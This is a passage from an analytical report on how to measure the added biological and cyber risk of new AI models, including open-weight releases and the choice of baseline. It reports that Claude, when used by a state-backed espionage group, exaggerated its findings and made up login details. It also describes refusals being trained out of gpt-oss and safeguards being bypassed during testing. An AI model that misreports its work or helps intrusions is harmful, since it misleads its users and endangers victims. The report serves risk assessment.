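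*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* goes further and argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for these studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, partly because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from an uplift study. Descriptions did help explain the laboratory results, for example by showing that models had recommended the wrong materials. But a company about to release a model does face a yes-or-no decision, and a description without an estimate of the effect's size does little to help it decide.

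Even a precise result of no gain would apply only to the models tested. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, so most of its models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since people are getting better at using models and developers have built more specialised tools for biology. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (recounted in James Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

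A higher score does not necessarily mean a higher risk either. If a model removes three of the six fatal flaws in a plan, the score improves but the plan still fails. None of the plans in RAND's trial, written with or without a model, was good enough to support an effective attack. OpenAI found that much dangerous information was already easy to find online, although biological attacks have been rare. It suggests that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise is more likely to hold attackers back. If so, better plans would add little risk until something else removed those obstacles.

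If a model adds nothing to what people can do using the internet without AI, it is unlikely to add anything for people who already have other AI models. But if it does add something, older models may already have provided some of that help. Zhang and colleagues gave people several models at once, so their result measures the combined effect of mid-2025 models, not what any one of them added to the others.

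Evidence on newer models comes mostly from their developers and concerns written work. In Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, biologists with doctorates reportedly scored about twice as high with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists reportedly scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 without, although graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The 2026 review cites evidence that current models can guide a user accurately through a complex virology procedure, but there was no control group, so this can't show how much better the user would do than with search. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of novices in a physical laboratory with 2026 models.

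## What changes when the comparison is with existing open-weight models?

When the baseline is an open-weight model that anyone can already download, the estimate of added risk usually comes out small. Researchers usually make this comparison by running the models on the same tests rather than recruiting volunteers, so the result depends on how hard they try to get the best performance from each model. The baseline also keeps rising as developers release new open-weight models.

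### Where the argument started

Much of the debate goes back to the framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in February 2024. It has six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters and laws.
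4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies of targeted email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of added risk (step 4). Their findings may still be correct. For example, a study can show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without showing that the model adds anything, because much of that information is already online.

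The framework doesn't always lead to a low estimate of added risk. For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk of open models to be low, partly because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the added risk to be considerable. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, which takes much less skill than using Photoshop, and can easily get round any restrictions.

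The choice of baseline also remains open. It can be the world as it is, including existing open-weight models, or one of several "other (possibly hypothetical) baselines", such as a world in which the developer offers the same model only through its own servers. These two baselines can give very different answers. Comparing the new model with existing open-weight models shows how much more capable it is, while comparing it with a restricted release of the same model shows how much risk the developer's control prevents, which may be little if people can easily get round the restrictions.

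Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that their framework can settle whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh added risks against added benefits, and it doesn't cover unforeseen kinds of misuse.

### The US government's version

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required a report on open-weight models from the Department of Commerce. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, wrote it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

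- It is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already public.

A risk has to meet all three conditions, so the result depends on the most demanding comparison. If a new open-weight model is far more dangerous than a search engine but only slightly more dangerous than the models people can already download, the slight difference is the one that counts. NTIA applies the last condition mainly to policies that would restrict the release of weights, since no policy can take back weights people already have.

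NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It concluded that the evidence available in July 2024 neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

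### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to get that evidence before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers tested how dangerous somebody could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained copies of it to stop refusing harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

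They compared these copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. In biology, the worst-case version of gpt-oss did as follows:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
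| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four external tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The model had never refused these tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Every version scored no higher than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

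According to Wallace and colleagues, two results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. First, even the worst-case copies were less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Second, people could already download models that were nearly as capable in biology, so gpt-oss would add little.

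Only the argument from existing open-weight models depends on what rivals have released. The argument from o3 is about absolute risk, judged by comparison with o3, and would hold even if no other open-weight model existed. The cybersecurity results can support only the argument from o3, because Wallace and colleagues used no other comparison model there. Those results don't show how much hacking ability gpt-oss added beyond what other open-weight models already offered.

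However, the argument from o3 depends on a trustworthy threshold, and outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. One recommendation was to give clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

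In the conference version of the paper, Wallace et al. (2026) conclude that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. Test scores alone can't establish that. Wallace et al. mention that models with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to run or retrain and how often they make things up. A model that is easier to use could attract more attackers, and in the earlier calculations, even one extra attempt a year can matter more than a tiny gap in ability.

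### What a fair comparison needs

Developers use the word *elicitation* for the effort to bring out what a model can do, for example by giving it tools or extra training. If they put unequal effort into two models, the comparison partly measures the effort. Let *u* be the number of points a model loses on a test because nobody got the best out of it. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + u_{\text{old}} - u_{\text{new}}$$

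where the true gap is the difference with full effort on both models.

Suppose a new model scores 60 as released and 70 after the best available training, while an existing open-weight model scores 58 and 68. The true gap is 2 points either way. Researchers who train only the new model will report a gap of 12 points. If they train only the existing one, the new model will look 8 points worse.

Putting equal effort into both models can still understate the gap between them if that effort is low. If the new model could reach 75 with training, the true gap would be 7 points, but comparing the two models as released would still show 2.

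Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss and gave it tools. They acknowledge that they didn't do the same for the other open-weight models, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it is, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little risk. The same omission would be a serious flaw in a study that claimed a new model was unusually dangerous.

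The researchers partly corrected for tools by including Perplexity's Deep Research, which appears to be DeepSeek R1 with web search. They report that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released, without its browser. On the troubleshooting test, even the version without their special training was clearly better than its rivals, so that training can't fully explain the lead.

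Safeguards also need equal treatment across models. On the written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss as released scored 0 because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the worst-case copy scored higher. Other models also refused some of the questions, and the researchers found ways around those refusals. If they had done this only for the other models, gpt-oss would have looked harmless on this test. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release, so the score of 0 is a poor measure of what people can get from it.

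The models also need comparable budgets, and researchers have to decide what to hold equal, such as tokens or spending. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) allowed each model up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, for each run of a simulated attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that length cost about 85 dollars with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about 1.19 dollars with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run.

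Repeated attempts can greatly raise a weaker model's chance of success. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss could solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges if it had 367 tries at each. That many tries would be a problem for an attacker who needs to avoid detection on a live system, but less so for one searching public code for flaws. The number of tries a fair comparison should allow therefore depends on the kind of attack.

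AISI estimates that the open-weight models it tested are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The true lag is probably a little shorter, because AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and acknowledges that it probably underestimated them slightly. A developer that used such scores as its baseline would overstate what its own model adds.

Using existing open-weight models as a baseline also requires knowing what those models can do in the worst case, which their developers have seldom measured. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to such models and reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none.

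### Each release joins the baseline

After OpenAI released gpt-oss, the next developer could include it in the baseline, just as OpenAI had included models from DeepSeek and others. Transformer therefore objects that OpenAI's approach rests on "a moving target".

The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar argument for its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company mainly asked whether Inkling and a smaller related model would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations test Inkling, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks.

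Thinking Machines treats this finding as important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling could make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, since the model handles images and audio and is easy to customise. The post doesn't name the comparison models or give scores, so readers can't judge how close the match was or whether the company put equal effort into each model.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 therefore contributed to Inkling, and it is also one of the existing models that make Inkling's added risk look small. If open-weight models help people build later ones, a comparison made on the day a model is released leaves out part of the risk that model adds.

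This way of justifying releases, which critics sometimes call circular, is not circular as long as each developer compares its model with others that are already public. Every comparison in the series can then be correct, although small additions may still add up to a large one. The reasoning becomes circular when developers count releases that haven't happened yet. Suppose two laboratories have equally capable models, and each expects the other to publish soon. Each can argue that its own release would add nothing, and both publish. If neither had relied on the other's expected release, both models might have stayed private.

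This baseline also gives the least cautious developer the most influence. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. If nine laboratories withhold their models and a tenth publishes, each of the nine can correctly claim that its own model would add very little risk.

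### Would withholding an equal model help?

The best reply to the critics is that a laboratory can't undo other people's releases. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another one prevents little harm and gives up real benefits. The earlier example with 20 attackers showed how small the prevented harm can be if all of them would switch to the existing model.

Open weights let people run models on private computers, increase competition with the large developers, and allow safety research that requires access to the weights. Thinking Machines notes, for example, that researchers learned how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because they could study open weights. Critics can still be right that risk accumulates over a series of releases, even if a single release adds little to the risk from existing models. But a laboratory that holds back alone won't stop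 others from releasing models unless its restraint persuades them to hold back too.

If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a new release adds little risk, but it also adds little benefit, because people can already use the existing model privately and do research on it. NTIA applies the same conditions to benefits as to risks for this reason. A developer is using two different baselines if it counts only the risks its release adds to those of existing models, but counts the full benefits of open models in general.

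A new model with the same scores as an older one may still be cheaper, have a more permissive licence, or work better in a neglected language. These differences matter to users, but they can also help attackers. Attackers who would not have used the older model instead, perhaps because they found it too difficult to run, can account for nearly all of the new model's added risk, as in the earlier example.

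The argument is also weaker for the developer of the most capable open-weight model, because that developer can't point to a public model that is equally capable. Thinking Machines acknowledges that neither of its models is at the frontier, and that its approach to safety will have to change as its models get closer.

### A 2026 framework for open-weight releases

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, accept part of this reasoning. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing a new model with existing tools and closed models. If the new model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, they consider the added risk minimal.

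They don't think a comparison at release settles the question, because others can retrain the model afterwards. They recommend assuming that a well-resourced attacker will do so, and testing again whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes materially. They also say a developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line" for unacceptable outcomes, with no exception for models whose equals are already public.

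They recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for models that exceed the best closed models, and only lighter checks for models well below them. This is an odd comparison for an open-weight release. A model can be well below the best closed models and still be the most capable one that anyone can download, in which case it gives attackers more capability to use without restrictions than any other open-weight model does. A model would also qualify for lighter checks if closed models improved enough, even though it had become no safer.

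Tse and colleagues also recommend considering options between publishing the weights and keeping the model private. They give the example of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI first gave to selected security partners for testing, then offered more widely through its servers. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release lets a developer see how people use a model, which a comparison of test scores can't show, while the developer can still withdraw access.

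## What should AI help with cyberattacks be compared with?

The best starting point is the tools and hired services that attackers already use. Internet search, the usual comparison in biology, is too vague a baseline for cyberattacks because the internet offers working attack software as well as information. Some of that software needs very little supervision. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread itself to more than 200,000 computers without any AI. A fair comparison also has to count the labour a model saves, since a model can help attackers a great deal without letting them do anything new.

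### What attackers already had

Security professionals developed many of these tools to test their own systems or their clients', and attackers use them too.

| Tool or service | What it automates | What still takes skill |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanners | Checking many machines for known flaws and outdated software | Working out which findings matter, and finding flaws nobody has listed |
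| Fuzzing | Feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording crashes | Setting up the test, and turning a crash into a usable attack |
| Public exploit collections | Supplying code that takes advantage of known flaws | Adapting the code to a particular target |
| Metasploit, an open-source testing suite | Launching ready-made exploits and managing the access they give | Choosing an exploit, getting past defences and deciding what to do next |
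| Cobalt Strike, a commercial suite that criminals often use in pirated copies | Controlling machines after a break-in | Getting in, moving through the network and avoiding detection |
| Criminal services | Providing ransomware, stolen logins, phishing kits or floods of traffic for a fee | Choosing victims, and finding sellers who aren't frauds or police |

The tools automate individual jobs, and people have mostly had to do the work in between. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tried to find out where the effort goes. They asked ten of Google's own attack specialists what it would take for a typical Google security expert, without AI, to repeat 13 major attacks, including WannaCry. On average, the estimates divided up as follows:

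| Phase of the attack | Share of resources |
|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software ("weaponization") | 36% |
| Researching the target | 19% |
| Stealing data, causing damage or otherwise achieving the goal | 18% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% |
| Delivering the attack to the target | 8% |
| Communicating with the compromised machines | 6% |
| Installing a lasting foothold | 3% |

These figures are rough. Only one or two experts estimated each attack, and estimates from Google experts may not hold for a typical criminal. The attacks were also exceptionally damaging, so the shares for everyday fraud could be quite different.

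### New abilities, cost and reach

A model can add to the existing tools by giving attackers new abilities, by reducing the money or time an attack takes, or by increasing the number of attackers or targets. Rodriguez and colleagues instead distinguish "capability uplift", meaning better skills that let more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", meaning greater scale and speed.

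An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Five skilled criminals work 240 days a year breaking into small companies. With existing tools, an attempt takes one of them 10 days and succeeds 20% of the time. A model cuts the time to 1 day but doesn't change the success rate. It also lets 15 beginners, who previously couldn't break in, make attempts that take 2 days and succeed 10% of the time.

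| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled criminals, existing tools | 120 | 20% | 24 |
| Skilled criminals, with the model | 1,200 | 20% | 240 |
| Beginners, with the model | 1,800 | 10% | 180 |

Break-ins rise from 24 a year to 420, although skilled attackers could already have carried out any one of them. The model gives the beginners a very important new ability, but not one that the best existing attackers lacked, so anyone who claims that a model provides new abilities has to specify for whom they are new. A test that gave the skilled criminals one target and plenty of time would also show no uplift, because their success rate stays at 20%.

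Attacks that become ten times cheaper won't necessarily become ten times more common, because criminals might run out of worthwhile targets or ways to launder the money. The nine-scenario risk model described earlier suggests that the importance of each factor also varies with the kind of attack.

### Google DeepMind's cost comparison

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing a model with a person who uses non-AI tools, one phase of an attack at a time. They think the main danger is that AI will greatly reduce the resources needed for the most demanding phases. They used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to help choose seven representative kinds of attack, such as phishing and denial of service. For each kind, they identify *bottlenecks*, defined in their expert survey as phases that take at least 10% of the resources, and test models on tasks from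 those phases.

A simple sum shows why the bottlenecks matter. If phase *i* accounts for a share *sᵢ* of the cost without AI, and a model makes that phase *kᵢ* times cheaper, then

$$\frac{\text{cost with the model}}{\text{cost without it}} = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{k_i}$$

Using the survey's average for each phase's share of the total cost, a model that made weaponization ten times cheaper and helped with nothing else would make an attack only about a third cheaper. Even if the three most expensive phases became free, the whole attack would be less than four times cheaper. A large drop in cost therefore requires help with nearly every phase, so an AI agent that is adequate at all of them could matter more than one that excels at a single phase. Adding up the phases' costs works less well for beginners. A phase they can't do at all has an effectively infinite cost, so help with that phase alone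 could make the whole attack possible.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of those that involved avoiding detection but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. They conclude that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. That may well be right, but the challenges are weak evidence for it because a success rate doesn't measure how much time or money an attacker would save.

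### An espionage campaign that used ordinary tools

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

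The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the code it wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists both the group's access to Claude Code and its use of the open-source tools under "Obtain Capabilities".

The campaign therefore shows little sign of new abilities, but the saving in labour looks large. If people supplied 10–20% of the effort and would otherwise have supplied all of it, the group needed five to ten times less human work. The real saving was probably smaller, because some of Claude's effort was useless. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work.

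The effect on reach is harder to judge. Anthropic writes that the group achieved a scale typical of nation-state campaigns, but a state group might have managed that without AI. Nobody outside the group knows how many organisations it would have attacked using only its own staff. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer example of greater reach, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month.

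How much risk Claude added in the espionage campaign also depends on whether the baseline includes other AI models. Anthropic can only observe the use of its own models, but it suspects that attackers use other companies' leading models in much the same way. If so, the group could have switched to a rival's model, and Claude added much less to the risk than AI as a whole did.

### AISI's simulated network attack

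The simulated 32-step attack mentioned earlier, AISI's "The Last Ones", runs from first reconnaissance to full control of a company network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. A newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

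The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no model had completed that attack before.

AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones". Finishing it is new for an AI model, but human experts can already carry out this kind of attack, so the results say more about cost than about new abilities. Suppose that an expert charges 100 dollars an hour and a model's attempt costs 400 dollars. The expert's attack costs 2,000 dollars. If each attempt is independent, the average cost of a success with the model is

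$$\frac{400}{0.3} \approx 1{,}330 \text{ dollars}$$

at 3 successes in 10, and about 670 dollars at 6 in 10. By this measure the model is already cheaper than the expert when it fails most of the time.

AISI's simulation, however, had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off security alerts. In a real network, an attacker who sets off an alert may not get a second attempt. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The test did not include gaining that access, but criminals already sell it, so some attackers could buy it.

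A model that completes 16 of 32 steps hasn't necessarily saved half the labour, because the remaining steps may be the hardest. The published comparisons are with other models and with an estimate of human time. They don't show how far a beginner would get with a scanner and Metasploit alone, which would best isolate what the model adds for beginners.

### Could small open models have found the same flaws?

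Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations first, so that they could fix important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable" at computer security. The flaws it found included a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. If cheap open-weight models could have found the same flaws, Mythos would have added much less to what attackers could already do.

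Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that they could do much of the same analysis. Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. So did Semgrep, another security company, which disputed what his tests showed in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026). The results depended heavily on what the models received in advance:

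| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, FreeBSD flaw | Only the flawed function, with notes on where its input came from | All 8 models found the flaw |
| Fort, OpenBSD flaw | Only the flawed function | 1 of 8 worked out the complete flaw |
| Semgrep, both flaws | The whole file, with a simple request to find the vulnerability | No complete answer from 5 models with 8 runs each |
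| Semgrep, both flaws | Only the flawed function | Most models identified part of the flaw |
| Fort's second study, FreeBSD flaw | The whole file, with AI-written notes and repeated checks | All 3 open-weight models found it at least once in 3 runs |

Fort acknowledges that his first tests often included hints, such as "consider wraparound behavior". Real attackers don't know in advance which function to look at, let alone what is wrong with it. Fort replies that a good automated system can narrow the search before a model looks at the code.

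The first tests also had a problem with false alarms. After a reader raised the issue, Fort gave the models the repaired FreeBSD function. Of the six he ran three times, only one correctly classified the code as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that flags both the broken and the repaired code provides no information about whether a flaw exists. Even a much lower rate of false alarms is a burden in a large program. If 10 of 10,000 functions have flaws, and a model finds all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about one alarm in 50 is real.

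In *System Over Model*, Fort answered part of this criticism with a simple scanner that examines every file and checks its own findings. On the FreeBSD file, the three open-weight models correctly ignored the repaired flaw in eight of nine runs. Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 FreeBSD files with a cheap closed model from OpenAI. Hundreds of possible flaws remained after the automatic checks. He reviewed the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants, and some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. API use for the whole project cost less than 100 dollars, not counting people's time. Fort also had hindsight on the Mythos flaw, because he built the scanner after Anthropic's announcement and tuned it for memory errors, the same type of flaw.

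Semgrep's comparison wasn't even-handed either. It didn't test Mythos, and it gave the other models a simple request, while Anthropic had used a system that ranked files and let Mythos test its guesses. Some of the apparent gap between Mythos and the other models may therefore come from the system around it. In reply to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort argued that people were confusing his small-model experiments with AISLE's much stronger full system. The full system shows what experts can achieve without Mythos, but it is a poor baseline for most attackers unless they can build or obtain something similar. They can, however, download the simple scanner, which Fort released publicly.

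The case for a large advance is stronger for turning flaws into working attacks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, calls this ability a "step-change" over earlier models. In Fort's tests, no model came up with Mythos's method of splitting the FreeBSD attack across 15 requests. Some suggested plausible alternatives, but nobody tried them.

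In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test this kind of work. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI is less sure about the ability to find flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to 100 million dollars in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Comparing models at equal spending would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget.

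### Thresholds without a clear baseline

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the thresholds of cyber ability at which AI developers promise extra precautions, and found that developers often don't define the baseline for terms such as "sufficient uplift". They also object that many of these thresholds focus on novel threats and could miss gradual improvements in common methods of attack. Such thresholds cover new abilities but may overlook the changes in cost and reach described earlier.

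They add that most developers compare new models with earlier AI, which could make growing danger seem like normal progress. The cyber thresholds they quote don't show this clearly, because none names earlier AI models as the comparison. Amazon refers to "other publicly available research or tools", which could mean scanners, open-weight models or both. Meta uses the price of criminal services as the comparison for some of its scenarios. One threshold from Magic, which develops AI for programming, includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new flaws, but the quoted wording doesn't give the starting cost.

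That omission can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose finding one kind of flaw costs an expert $1 million without AI, $200,000 with existing models and $80,000 with a new one. The new model cuts the cost 12.5-fold compared with no AI, but only 2.5-fold compared with existing models.

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that people can update as evidence arrives. One advantage is that the builders have to write down the probabilities before the new AI model appears, which gives them an explicit baseline.

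### Counting the defenders

The comparisons so far count only what attackers gain. Defenders use the same scanners and fuzzers, and increasingly the same AI models. For example, Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. The net added risk is the change in harm after attackers and defenders have both adapted.

The race to install software updates shows how the balance can go either way. As Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, explain, a published fix helps attackers to locate the flaw, and many machines remain vulnerable until their owners install it. If attackers need *a* days to build an attack from the fix, and an organisation needs *d* days to install it, then

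$$\text{days exposed} = \max(0,\; d - a)$$

Suppose that attackers need 20 days to exploit a flaw and an organisation needs 30 to install the fix, which leaves it exposed for 10. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and nothing else changes, the exposure rises to 28 days. If the organisation also uses AI and installs the fix in 10 days, the exposure falls to 8 days, less than before the model existed. An organisation that can't update quickly, perhaps because it runs old equipment, would still be more exposed than before.

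The baseline also has to account for defenders' use of AI. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that AI has long been vital to cyber defence, so a no-AI baseline has to exclude defenders' AI tools too. An estimate that removes only the attackers' AI overstates how much harm AI adds overall, because its baseline is a world in which only defenders have AI. For a single new model, the relevant benefit is what it gives defenders beyond the models they already have. Giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could lower the net risk, provided they find the flaws and install the fixes before attackers get something equally capable.

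## How long does a new model's added risk last?

Most of the risk a new model adds lasts only until attackers can get something equally useful elsewhere, a delay called the *lag*. Recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about three to ten months, depending on the capability and the test. The earlier one-year example kept the gap between models fixed, so it didn't cover the case where a rival model catches up partway through the year.

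### Adding up the risk over the lag

Let *r*₁(*t*) be the yearly rate of successful attacks at time *t* with the new model, and *r*₀(*t*) the rate without it. If a rival catches up after a lag of *L* years, then

$$\text{added successes} = \int_0^L \left[ r_1(t) - r_0(t) \right] dt$$

which is the yearly difference summed over the lag.

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, and each has a 1.00% chance of success with the new model and 0.40% with the best alternative. The new model then adds 20 × 0.60%, or 0.12, expected successes a year. If a rival closes the gap all at once after five months, the new model adds a total of 0.12 × 5/12 = 0.05 successes. If the gap closes steadily over the five months, the average gap is half as large and the total is 0.025. Real rivals improve in steps, so the true total may fall between these two figures. For example, if one rival release closed half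 the gap midway through the five months and another closed the rest at the end, the total would be about 0.038.

Nobody knows the lag in advance. When the gap closes all at once, the expected total depends on the average lag, so even a small chance of a long delay can raise it substantially. With an 80% chance of three months and a 20% chance of 13, the average is five months and the expected total is again 0.05. A laboratory that used only the most likely lag, three months, would get 0.03.

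The rival must also be as easy for attackers to use as the new model. A closed model with strong safeguards wouldn't end the lag for an open-weight release, even if it scored higher on every test. Most measurements therefore track the best open-weight models, which anyone can use without restrictions.

### Measured lags

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first scored as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with an index from the company Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) use Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How far behind are open models* instead sets thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually every 5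 percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open one does.

Other estimates cover narrower abilities. AISI's July 2026 study used its own hacking tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber skills. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which rated hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, in five fields including cybersecurity and maths. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

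| What the tests cover | Open-weight models | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Average, to October 2025 | About 3 | Emberson |
| General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Nine public benchmarks | Best available | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Eight private benchmarks | Best available | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
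| Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | CAISI, in The Decoder |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 | AISI |
| Cyber | Open models in general | 5.7 | Lyptus, in The Decoder |
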